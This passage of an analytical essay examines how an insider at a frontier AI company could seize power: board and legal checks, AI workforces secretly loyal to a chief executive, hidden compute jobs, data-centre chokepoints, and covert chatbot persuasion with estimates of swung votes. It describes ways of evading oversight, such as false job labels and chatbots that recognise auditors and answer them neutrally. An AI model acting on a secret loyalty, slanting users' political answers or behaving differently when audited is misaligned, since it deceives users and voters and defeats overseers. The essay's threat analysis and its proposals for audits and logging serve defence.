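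Kolter's committee can order changes to safety procedures and can halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Unless the committee intervenes, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee can stop a reckless launch, but a power grab may not involve a launch. An insider who wants exclusive use of a powerful model would not object if the committee kept it off the market. To prevent such exclusive use, the committee would need to know who was using the model inside OpenAI and be able to stop them.

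### When the order is unlawful

No class of shares entitles its owner to break the law. Directors and executives have fiduciary duties, which legally require them to act carefully and to put the company's interests ahead of their own. A founder who diverted the company's computing power to a private plot would breach these duties even if they held all the votes. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, courts consider it disloyal to knowingly make a company break the law, even if the crime is profitable.

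Somebody still has to enforce the duty, which is much harder at some companies than at others. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, where the law presumes that directors and executives acted in good faith. A shareholder who sues them on the company's behalf has to prove something like fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law. Plotting a coup would surely qualify, but SpaceX allows such a lawsuit only from shareholders who together own at least 3% of the company, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offer price. Delaware lets shareholders with $2 million of stock sue a listed public benefit corporation for failing to balance its obligations, so far more people could sue Anthropic's directors than could sue Musk.

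However, lawsuits are slow, and a coup could be over before the first hearing. They are better suited to stopping a power grab that takes years, such as gradually diverting the company's products to serve one person's politics.

The duty to balance profit against a public purpose gives Anthropic's directors a legal reason to refuse something lucrative but dangerous, and it also gives a chief executive a respectable way to justify decisions that cost investors money. A chief executive who keeps the best model private might believe that releasing it would be unsafe, or might want sole access to it. Investors and even directors could struggle to tell which.

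Dismissing the insider is faster than suing, if anyone has the power to do it. The boards of OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet can dismiss their chief executives. Meta's directors could dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could use his votes to replace them and return. SpaceX's directors can't remove Musk. Prosecutors could still charge either man, and a court could bar him from running the company, but someone would first have to tell prosecutors about the plot.

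That somebody would probably be an employee who had refused to help. A controlling founder can keep dismissing employees who refuse until one agrees. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and then his deputy resigned, and the next official in line fired the prosecutor that evening. The resignations turned the order into a national scandal. An insider planning a power grab needs secrecy even more than Nixon did, and a founder who replaced three heads of security in a week would attract attention. The power to replace people is therefore most useful for orders that look innocent, such as the demands Forethought expects for unmonitored access to models.

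### Fewer people to ask

Forethought's argument about replacing staff with loyal AI applies directly to what happened at OpenAI, where a letter signed by 700 employees would have carried much less weight if AI had been doing most of their work. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that its AI would increasingly improve its AI. If the plan succeeds, Anthropic could need far fewer people, and the employees' special votes might then belong to a small group who all know the chief executive personally.

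A company that can run without its staff can also run without its chief executive. Anyone who seized OpenAI in November 2023 might have been left with rented computers and few staff. If AI agents had been doing the work, whoever controlled the trained models, the data centres and the administrators' passwords would have controlled the workforce too. The board could then have dismissed Altman and kept the company running, as could a government that had seized the company or an engineer who had stolen the passwords.

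Automation shifts power from employees to whoever the AI systems obey, who may not be the chief executive. If the systems obey whoever the board lawfully appoints, automation makes a rogue chief executive easier to remove. But neither a new board nor a government that had seized the company could rely on the systems to follow its orders if they were secretly loyal to the chief executive. Directors would need a reliable way to check for such loyalty before relying on the systems to run the company.

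There would also be a long period in which AI does most of the work but a few engineers still manage its training and access. One resignation among 700 engineers changes nothing, but on a team of five, one person who refuses to help could delay a plot for weeks, and one who talks could end it. Such a small team helps an insider who can choose all five for their loyalty, but is a serious problem for one who can't. A suspicious board couldn't overrule Musk or Zuckerberg for long, so they would find it easier to choose a loyal team than Amodei or Altman would.

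### How far one person could direct each company

This is a rough ranking, from the company that one person could direct most easily to the one where it would be hardest:

| Rank | Company | Person | Command | Main obstacle inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SpaceX | Elon Musk | 82.3% of votes, the whole board and the top executive posts | Staff who refuse or talk |
| 2 | Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% of votes, chief executive and chairman | The same, plus a board that could briefly dismiss him |
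| 3 | OpenAI | Sam Altman | Chief executive, with strong staff support in 2023 | The Foundation can replace every director |
| 4 | Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Chief executive and one of seven founders who share 50.1% of votes | The trust elects four of seven directors |
| 5 | Alphabet | Sundar Pichai, or Page or Brin alone | Executive authority, or a large minority of votes | Nobody has both |

The first two places are fairly secure. Only a huge change in share ownership, or a rule change that Musk would have to accept, would move SpaceX from the top.

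The order of the other three is much less certain. OpenAI ranks above Anthropic mainly because of what happened over four days in 2023, when it had a different structure and a much smaller staff. Altman's employees might not rescue him a second time, and directors who remember the first attempt would probably prepare better for another. Anthropic's place depends on whether its founders would oppose one another. They have worked together for years, and if the other six would always side with Amodei, he effectively has a majority of the general votes and chooses three directors. Anthropic would then belong above OpenAI, particularly if the founders can win over enough employees to overrule the trust.

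Control of Alphabet could change the most. If Page and Brin acted together, they could replace the board, appoint one of themselves chief executive and have much the same position as Zuckerberg has at Meta. They would have to do this in public, at a company with many employees who are used to taking orders from someone else.

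## Money, data centres and energy compared with those of states

Whoever controls a frontier AI company also controls a great deal of money and machinery, at least on paper. In November 2026, Anthropic priced its shares at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, nearly five times Portugal's GDP. A fairer comparison between AI companies and countries gives a much smaller number.

### Market value and GDP

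GDP is a flow, the value of what a country produces in one year. A company's market value is a stock, the price of owning the company and its expected future profits. Dividing one by the other doesn't show how much richer a company is than a country, just as owning a $500,000 house doesn't make someone ten times as rich as a nurse who earns $50,000 a year.

The price also depends on most owners not selling. Anthropic's offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share (Ruwitch, 2026, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand*). That is about 980 million shares, or about 5% of the company. The $1.5 trillion figure values the other 95% at the same price per share, which would collapse if all the owners tried to sell at once.

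The company figure comparable to GDP is value added, which is a company's sales minus what it buys from other businesses. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion. It spent about $9.86 billion of that on computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, and nearly all of this went to other companies. Subtracting it leaves $7.1 billion, or $28 billion over a year at the same rate. Portugal's GDP is around $310 billion, so Anthropic produces at most about 9% as much as Portugal. The true share is lower because Anthropic also buys things other than computing, but it is rising quickly.

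### What the companies earn, spend and owe

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was twelve times what it had been a year earlier, but it made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company attributed the loss to renting $5 billion of computing at short notice, when prices are much higher, and to a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The share offering then added as much as $81 billion to this, less whatever went to existing shareholders who sold.

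Alphabet is much bigger. It took in $127.6 billion in the same quarter and made an operating profit of $40.6 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). But its capital spending, which goes largely on data centres and the chips inside them, was $51.4 billion. According to Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026), that was 121% of the cash its business generated, and Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes during the quarter.

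SpaceX raised $75 billion in its June offering, and $85.7 billion once the underwriters had bought their extra shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). OpenAI was earning at a rate of more than $25 billion a year by February 2026. By November it had reportedly cut the target for its next funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion.

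The largest figures are commitments to future spending. In early November Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of them, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A week later it raised the total to $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and about half before the end of 2030 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). About $214 billion of the earlier total either depends on conditions, such as a partner finding finance, or can still be cancelled. Alphabet has $1.08 trillion of commitments (Rijo, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, 2026).

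These sums are bills, not wealth, so an insider can't spend them on something else. They might still help a company, because landlords and lenders who have built for a single tenant would lose a lot if a government shut that tenant down, and some of them would probably lobby against a shutdown.

Companies measure their computing capacity by the electrical power it can draw. OpenAI told investors that it had 1.9 gigawatts (GW) for 2025, and Anthropic reported 1.4 GW, according to Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B*. OpenAI also projected 30 GW by 2030. Parekh's *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (2026) puts Anthropic's planned capacity at 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and over 15 GW in 2028. Both companies were trying to attract investors at the time, so the plans are probably optimistic.

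Anthropic has contracts for much of that growth. One agreement with Amazon covers up to 5 GW of new capacity and commits Anthropic to spending more than $100 billion over ten years. Some of its contracts for dedicated power and data centres last 20 years, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). These contracts require Anthropic to pay for computing even if it doesn't use it, and to cover fuel costs without a cap.

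### Anthropic and Portugal

Portugal has between ten and eleven million people and fewer than 30,000 troops, so it closely resembles the country that the rogue group wanted to control. The table compares it with Anthropic, using rounded 2024 figures for Portugal.

| | Anthropic | Portugal | Anthropic as a share of Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | $68 billion (third-quarter revenue × 4) | $110 billion in taxes and social contributions | 62% |
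| Yearly investment | $1 billion (first-half spending on property and equipment × 2) | $8 billion of public investment | 12% |
| The same, counting rented computing | $71 billion of commitments due within a year | $8 billion | About 880% |
| Yearly military spending | None | $5 billion | 0% |
| Yearly electricity | 44 terawatt-hours (5 GW × 8,760 hours) | 51 terawatt-hours | 86% |

Anthropic's income is impressive beside Portugal's tax revenue, but it is much less secure because Anthropic's customers, unlike taxpayers, can choose to stop paying. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A company that used its product against a government could lose many such customers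 within weeks. A state can also raise taxes in an emergency, whereas Anthropic cut customers' bills by about $600 million between the second and third quarters through lower prices and discounts.

The two investment rows differ so much because Anthropic rents nearly everything. The first row counts only what each side buys to keep, so it is the strict comparison. The second is closer to the scale of what Anthropic can use, but it compares rent with purchases. Alphabet is easier to compare with states because it buys so much of its own equipment. Its capital spending in one quarter was about six times what Portugal's government invests in a year. At that rate, it would spend more than $200 billion in a year, which is more than twice Britain's defence budget.

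None of this spending buys soldiers. Portugal's $5 billion pays for armed people who are legally bound to obey orders. Anthropic's cash and credit at the end of September could have covered that bill for almost 30 years, but this would not have obliged any Portuguese officer to obey the company.

The electricity figure is an upper bound for 5 GW of capacity, because data centres rarely run at full power all year. At 80% of capacity, Anthropic would use about 35 terawatt-hours, or 69% of what Portugal uses. Both figures measure electricity the company needs from others. A company that only consumes power can't threaten to cut anyone off, the way a state that owns power stations can, and could be cut off itself.

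The comparison also depends on which state Anthropic faces. Portugal can block Anthropic's services at home, but it can't send police to a data centre in Texas. The United States can, and it uses a little over 4,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, so Anthropic's 44 terawatt-hours would be about 1% of its total. Anthropic's yearly income is between 1% and 2% of what the US federal government collects in taxes. An AI company like Anthropic is therefore economically comparable to some states that can't physically reach its data centres, but tiny compared with the United States, which can. A small country threatened by an AI company might have to ask the US government for help.

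### Diverting the money

A private force costing $5 billion, Portugal's yearly military budget, would take about 3% of the cash and credit Anthropic had in September. But for a chief executive to spend that money, someone in the finance department would have to make the payment and a bank would have to process it, and a deal of that size would ordinarily go to the board. Outside auditors would later examine the annual accounts, though the third-quarter figures are unaudited.

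Auditors look for errors large enough to mislead investors rather than checking every payment. A common rule of thumb puts that threshold at 0.5% to 1% of revenue, which is $340 million to $680 million for a company with annual revenue of $68 billion. A dishonest executive might therefore disguise $50 million as consultancy fees for a while, although auditors would treat any theft by an executive as serious if they found it. The $50 million would pay 500 people $100,000 each for a year.

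However, a rogue group with an excellent model might earn or steal $50 million by itself. A frontier AI company has far more money than that, but an insider could not hide spending on a much larger scale. The company's money therefore gives an insider less of an advantage in secret spending than its total wealth suggests.

Much of the money also comes with conditions. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic instead of rent for its chips. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Anthropic can use the notes only to pay for equipment it leases from Broadcom and can never draw them as cash. The interest rate on new notes rises from 9% to 13% while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, so an insider who neglected the business would lose some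 of the money.

Anthropic has already promised much of the rest. The $70.7 billion due for computing in the year to September 2027 is slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue, so if sales stopped growing, those bills would absorb all of its revenue and salaries would have to come out of savings. Anthropic has savings, and its sales are growing fast, but a secret project costing billions would soon compete with those bills for money.

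An insider would do better to spend the money openly on something with a plausible business purpose than to steal it. A company might have good reasons to buy a robotics firm or hire hundreds of security guards, so nobody has to falsify an invoice. The board has to approve the purchase, but it doesn't have to know about the plot. This is slower than theft and leaves a public record, but it can be done on a larger scale. Whether it leads to power depends on what the company buys and who controls it afterwards.

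Insiders can use their own money more easily, because no board has to approve how they spend it. At the offer price, each Anthropic founder's shares are worth about $20 billion, four times Portugal's yearly military spending. But executives of listed companies in the US must disclose sales of their shares within two business days, and a very large sale would push the price down. Musk's stake in SpaceX was worth more than $700 billion at the offer price, but he would also lose votes if he sold much of it.

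A founder's fortune is smaller than the company's, but the founder can use it far more easily and keeps it after being dismissed. A senior engineer would probably have no such fortune.

### Who owns the machines

Anthropic runs its models mainly on chips and in data centres that it rents from other companies, chiefly Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It also has deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). All four suppliers compete with Anthropic in AI. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud providers might put their own computing needs first and learn about its business from its usage.

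Even the data centres set aside for Anthropic belong to other companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the ownership of one large project. Investors lend $34.5 billion to a company created to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Developers have set up separate companies at five sites, which borrow about $15.2 billion, own the data centres and lease them to Fluidstack, which rents the space to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying for the chips, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold.

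Most of these parties care about being paid, and an insider could plot for years without missing a payment. A landlord can see how much electricity a building uses, but probably not what the software inside is for. The arrangement matters more after someone discovers the plot, because a government could then put pressure on the lenders, the landlord, Fluidstack or Broadcom without having to persuade anyone at Anthropic.

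SpaceX could withdraw its machines more simply by ending its agreements with Anthropic. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes two agreements that either side can end on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one and March for the other. At full delivery they would be worth about $3.1 billion a month, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its computing in an average month of the third quarter. Musk could therefore deprive a rival of a very large part of its capacity by ending both, although Anthropic would have three months to find a replacement.

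Alphabet and SpaceX are in a stronger position because they own large numbers of chips, so a founder who controlled either company would depend on fewer suppliers. Anthropic is trying to reduce its dependence on suppliers by leasing chips directly and placing them in dedicated facilities, but other firms will still own and run those facilities. It has also written software that distributes work across its suppliers and four families of chips, so losing one supplier would hurt Anthropic but not shut it down.

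### Cutting off a data centre

A company can't hide or move a data centre. The five sites in Epoch AI's study have a combined capacity of 1,430 megawatts. The largest, Meridian Arc, has 430 megawatts, as much as a fair-sized power station produces. All five have published names and known developers. A government with authority over a site could order the grid operator to disconnect it. Batteries and backup generators might keep part of the site running for hours or days, but police could stop fuel deliveries.

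Some of Anthropic's planned sites will generate their own electricity from natural gas. This would protect them if the grid failed or the operator disconnected them, but the gas arrives through a pipeline that someone else controls. A government could still cut off their power by going through the gas supplier instead of the grid operator.

New chips are even easier to stop, because most advanced chips are imported and customs officers can hold them at the border. The chips in Epoch AI's example are due to arrive in about 16 batches over a little more than a year, and the lenders release their money as the chips arrive. An order to stop deliveries would therefore affect expansion immediately, but it would have almost no effect on the chips already installed, which can work for years.

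If a government closed one site, a company with copies of its model in several places could move its most important work elsewhere. The government would therefore have to act at many sites at about the same time, some of them possibly abroad. It would also be switching off a service that hospitals, banks and its own departments might be using. These are reasons for a government to hesitate, and an insider who expected opposition would try to make them stronger, but none of them would physically prevent it from acting.

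The data centres do fairly well on the first two of the four questions, since the company can use them and its executives decide what they do. They do badly on the fourth, because an insider would have to benefit from them before a government with authority over them decided to act. It therefore matters how much an insider could do with them unnoticed.

### Borrowing computing time

The company has already paid for its chips, so diverting computing time to a plot requires no payment to an outsider, and the work looks much like any other internal project. In the third quarter of 2026, 1% of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure was about $99 million. If running one AI worker cost $5 an hour, a price chosen only for illustration, this would pay for about 9,000 of them working around the clock all quarter. They could study which officials might be open to persuasion, look for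 weaknesses in a ministry's software or rehearse the plan. Executives could not easily take $99 million in cash every quarter for the same purpose.

Research is the most natural place to hide such work. Kahn puts the cost of serving Anthropic's customers at $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026, while Global Data Center Hub gives $8.9 billion for all its computing and infrastructure. If the two figures are comparable, nearly three-quarters of the spending went on something other than serving customers, presumably mostly research. Customers don't complain when a research job disappears, and researchers often run large experiments that produce nothing useful.

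However, computing is scarce inside these companies. Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded what it could serve, so its teams presumably compete for chips. Someone whose experiment is repeatedly delayed by an unexplained job has a strong motive to ask what the job is. This accidental safeguard would weaken if capacity grew faster than demand or if AI systems took over the scheduling.

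The companies publish very little about who may use their computing for internal work, how much they may use, or who checks. In May 2025 Anthropic said that it required two people to authorise access to its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and that it limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Those controls are designed to stop somebody from stealing a model. They would do much less to stop an executive from using it on the company's own machines, because the weights would not need to leave those systems.

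A useful control would record every large internal job, its purpose and who requested it, and show the record to someone the chief executive can't dismiss. Forethought and Amodei have both proposed steps toward this. Without such a record, an executive might need only a project name and a few cooperative engineers to start such a job. An engineer who manages the scheduling software might need only a false label, though colleagues could discover it in a routine review. A rogue group that wanted the same 9,000 AI workers would have to pay about $99 million a quarter to rent the machines from a company that could ask what they were for.

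## Chatbots as a channel for political influence

The biggest AI companies already have audiences of about a billion regular users, which a rogue group could not rent as it can rent computers. An insider who can change a chatbot's instructions can change what it tells all of those users. Whether that amounts to political power depends on how often people discuss politics with the chatbot, how much it changes their views, and how long the change lasts.

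### The audience

*OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reported, from internal company data, that ChatGPT had close to a billion weekly users at the end of July. ChatGPT has since passed that number, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. The table compares ChatGPT with its rivals using June 2026 estimates by the research firm Sensor Tower, taken from Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026).

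| Assistant | Users | Share of the market |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.1 billion | 46.4% |
| Gemini | 662 million | 27.7% |
| Claude | 245 million | 10.3% |
| Any other, including Grok | Under about 120 million | Under 5% |

Meta AI is hard to rank against other chatbots. Meta said in May 2025 that a billion people used it each month, but most of them probably use it inside WhatsApp, Instagram or Facebook, so an estimate based on separate chatbot apps would miss them. Grok also has users inside the social network X. International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) reports that Grok's growth had largely stalled by December while Gemini and Claude were gaining on ChatGPT, but it warns that the companies count users differently.

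Most chatbot users rarely mention politics. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, examined 4.3 million public conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9%, using a definition broad enough to include questions about government benefits. People mostly wanted information, a draft or help with a document. Users had agreed to share these conversations or had made them public, so the sample may not be typical.

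*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, just before the final month of the midterm campaign. About 5.75% of the conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% concerned elections or voting. Only one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation. People use chatbots somewhat more for news. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of 48 countries and territories, 7% of respondents said they used a chatbot for news each week, as did 15% of those under 25.

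### What one conversation can do

A chatbot can argue for a position or choose which facts and sources to present. For example, it could tell someone who asks about a wealth tax how much the tax would raise but not how many people might emigrate. A chatbot that somebody uses every day could also shape their views over months, using what it remembers about their job and worries to decide when to mention the tax. Most experiments have tested argument, which is the easiest of the three to test in a paid survey.

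*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes on average, and then rated it again. The researchers compared their answers with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

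The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, shifted people's opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 9.1 for Grok-3. When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment a month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Much of the models' persuasive effect came from facts, or claims that sounded like facts. Models told to provide information moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. About 81% of the models' claims were accurate overall. But the most persuasive combination of model and methods would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to be the reason for the larger effect, because telling a model to invent information gave no significant advantage. A model that makes more claims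 seems to persuade more people and also make more mistakes.

In the same study, a small open model that can run on a laptop was as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o after some extra training. Persuasive AI may therefore be hard to keep in a few hands. A rogue group could match a large company's arguments quite cheaply, though it would still need an audience.

For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned voters in real elections to a short conversation with a chatbot that promoted one side, and asked about their preferences before and after. More than 2,300 Americans took part two months before the 2024 presidential election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the usual effect of political advertisements, according to AIhub's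 *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

Changing how warmly people feel about a candidate is easier than changing their vote. The pro-Harris chatbot added 2.1 points to the share of participants who said they would vote for Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot added 1.4 points to Trump's share. Each chatbot also made its candidate's supporters about 2.5 points more likely to say they would vote at all.

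The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. Poles who talked to a chatbot promoting Rafał Trzaskowski were 9.5 points more likely to choose him than those whose chatbot promoted his rival, Karol Nawrocki. In Canada, the equivalent figure for Mark Carney was 8.4 points. Both figures are differences between chatbots promoting opposing candidates, so one chatbot alone probably has about half the effect. Roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

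In the American experiment, the pro-Trump chatbot's first message scored about 35 points lower for accuracy than the pro-Harris chatbot's on a 100-point scale, though the gap had shrunk to under 10 points by the fourth message. Twelve other models given the same task showed the same pattern. All participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the experiments don't show how persuasive a chatbot would be to people who had opened it for some other reason.

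*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with skilled people in nearly 19,000 conversations. The AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. Its advantage seems to come from speed. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

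In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, which had been 7.3 points. A company that wanted to change an election result this way would have to persuade voters shortly before the election or do so repeatedly.

### Choosing what people see

Leaving something out is much less conspicuous than arguing. Velez and colleagues tested the effect of omission in a smaller experiment before their main one. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot, which either described it favourably or weighed its advantages and drawbacks. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread), and 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later. The effect is modest, and it depended on the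 researchers choosing the topic.

Social media companies make similar choices when they rank posts. For three months around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta showed thousands of Facebook and Instagram users posts in date order instead of their usual feeds. These users spent less time on the apps and saw more political posts, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change.

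Later experiments on X had larger effects. In a 2023 experiment, nearly 5,000 American users used either the ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Those who switched to the ranked feed became somewhat more conservative on several topics, but those who switched away from it did not become less conservative. In 2024, researchers used a browser extension to show people fewer or more posts expressing hostility to the other party. After about ten days, participants' feelings towards that party had changed by around two points on a 100-point scale.

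A social media feed has an advantage over a chatbot in political influence, because it can show political posts to people who never asked for them, and users expect a feed to contain other people's opinions. A chatbot that gives opinions about elections when asked for a recipe looks broken. In May 2025, for example, Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball.

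Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out that even if every campaign can buy the best model, its developer could also favor one side by choosing which positions the model will argue for. A campaign that noticed its chatbot was writing weak speeches could switch to a competitor, so this leverage depends on one company's model being much better than the others.

### Eight weeks of hints

The main experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closest to what a scheming insider might do. They built a chatbot and had participants use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of the participants to different versions for eight more weeks. One version had a secret addition to its system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before the user types anything. The addition instructed the chatbot to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic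 income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

The researchers chose UBI because few people have firm opinions about it and because it fits into conversations about jobs and money. Even so, the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the participants hadn't encountered it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but 40% of participants still hadn't encountered it by the end.

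Eight weeks of chatbot hints moved opinions on universal basic income by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation at the end moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. If the policy had been on a ballot, the hints would have shifted about 1% of votes and the open conversation 21%.

The rarity of persuasive conversations explains only part of the difference. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions changed no more. Passing remarks are weak arguments, apparently even when someone encounters several of them. The weekly surveys also showed no sign of the effect growing over time.

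The experiment wasn't perfectly realistic. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, which would have increased exposure. On the other hand, they changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could also train a model to be persuasive. The participants had used the chatbot for a month, while many people have used ChatGPT for years.

### Estimating the effect on an election

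Poland's presidential run-off in June 2025 is a good test case because it was close and Lin and colleagues had run an experiment there. Nawrocki beat Trzaskowski by about 370,000 votes out of 20.8 million, so about 185,000 people switching sides would have changed the result.

Suppose that a company had secretly wanted Trzaskowski to win and that 40% of voters used its chatbot. Suppose also that a fifth of those users discussed the election with it during the last two months, and that the chatbot argued for him every time. A shift of 5 points, of which a third lasts until election day, then gives:

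20.8 million × 40% × 20% × 5% × ⅓ ≈ 28,000 votes

That is about 15% of what the company needed. The 40% is only an illustration. The 20% is also a guess, but the Claude figures give some idea of its size. If every user had ten conversations a week for eight weeks, and each conversation had a 0.51% chance of being about the election, about a third of users would discuss it at least once. The real share would be lower, because many people use chatbots less often and people keen on politics probably have most of the election conversations.

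Changing one assumption at a time shows what matters most:

| Change | Votes switched |
|---|---|
| No change | 28,000 |
| The chatbot argues only when somebody asks whom to vote for | 500 |
| A rival chatbot with 60% as many users argues for the other side | 11,000 |
| Someone exposes the slant, and half of users ignore the chatbot's arguments | 14,000 |
| The chatbot argues with every user, and a third of the effect lasts | 139,000 |
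| The chatbot argues with every user just before the vote | 416,000 |

The biggest obstacle is that users choose the topic. If the company could make every user sit through a political argument the day before the election, it would gain more than twice the votes it needed, but millions of people would notice. Opponents would have little time to reply before the vote, although they could demand an investigation afterwards.

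The UBI experiment allows another estimate, because its result already includes people who never encountered the argument. A shift of 1% among 8.3 million users would be 83,000 votes, less than half of what the company needed. But the margin of error is wide, from a small loss of votes to a gain of more than 300,000. The researchers expect the effect to be smaller in a prominent election, where people have firmer opinions and hear from both sides.

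Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by only 11,779 votes, so about 5,900 people switching sides would have changed the result there. Under the same assumptions, but with the smaller American effect of about 2 points, a chatbot would switch roughly 2,700 of Georgia's 5 million voters, or 8,000 if the conversations took place just before the vote. A company could therefore plausibly tip a nearly tied election, but it would have to guess which elections would be that close and take the risk of slanting its product beforehand.

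An insider might also benefit from a smaller effect. A candidate who believes a company can win them the election may offer favours for its help, or avoid angering it, even if the belief is wrong. Politicians already worry about newspaper owners for much the same reason.

### Noticing the slant

Users are not very good at detecting when a chatbot is misleading them or trying to influence them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, how strongly people felt that their chatbot had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. In the UBI experiment, participants whose chatbot had the secret instructions did notice a small difference. On a five-point scale, they rated it 0.13 points higher for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for bias than other participants rated theirs. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to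 a friend.

These differences are averages, and no single user could be sure of them. Participants with the slanted chatbot sent about as many messages as those with the ordinary one. A company might lose some customers over a slant like this, but probably not before the slant affected an election.

An outside auditor is much more likely than a user to detect this kind of influence. If a chatbot raises a topic in 3.4% of conversations, someone who has 100 similar conversations with it has about a 97% chance of seeing the topic at least once. One mention proves little, since an honest chatbot might also bring up UBI. The auditor would have to ask the chatbot the same questions every week, save the answers, and look for a change. Velez and colleagues recommend audits like this.

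A company could make slanted answers harder to detect by giving them only to certain people, such as users in marginal constituencies. It might also try to recognise auditors and give them neutral answers, much as Volkswagen's software reduced its diesel cars' emissions when it detected a test. Auditors would then need to collect answers from many real users' accounts, with the users' permission. Employees who can see the system prompt could also discover any instructions in it to slant answers.

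Secretly slanting a chatbot's political answers is riskier for an insider than secretly using the company's computers, because users have copies of the slanted answers. But an audit of those answers protects an election only if someone publishes the result before the vote and enough people believe it.

### Amodei's warning about brainwashing

Amodei's warning that AI companies could brainwash their users is based on a prediction about future models. He thinks much more powerful models that knew people well and influenced them over months or years would probably be capable of "essentially brainwashing many (most?) people into any desired ideology or attitude".

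The experiments offer little evidence that this describes current chatbots. Eight weeks of hints hardly changed people's minds about a policy most of them had barely considered, and an ideology is surely harder to change. Giving a model personal information about the user also helped little, adding less than half a point to its effect on average in a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

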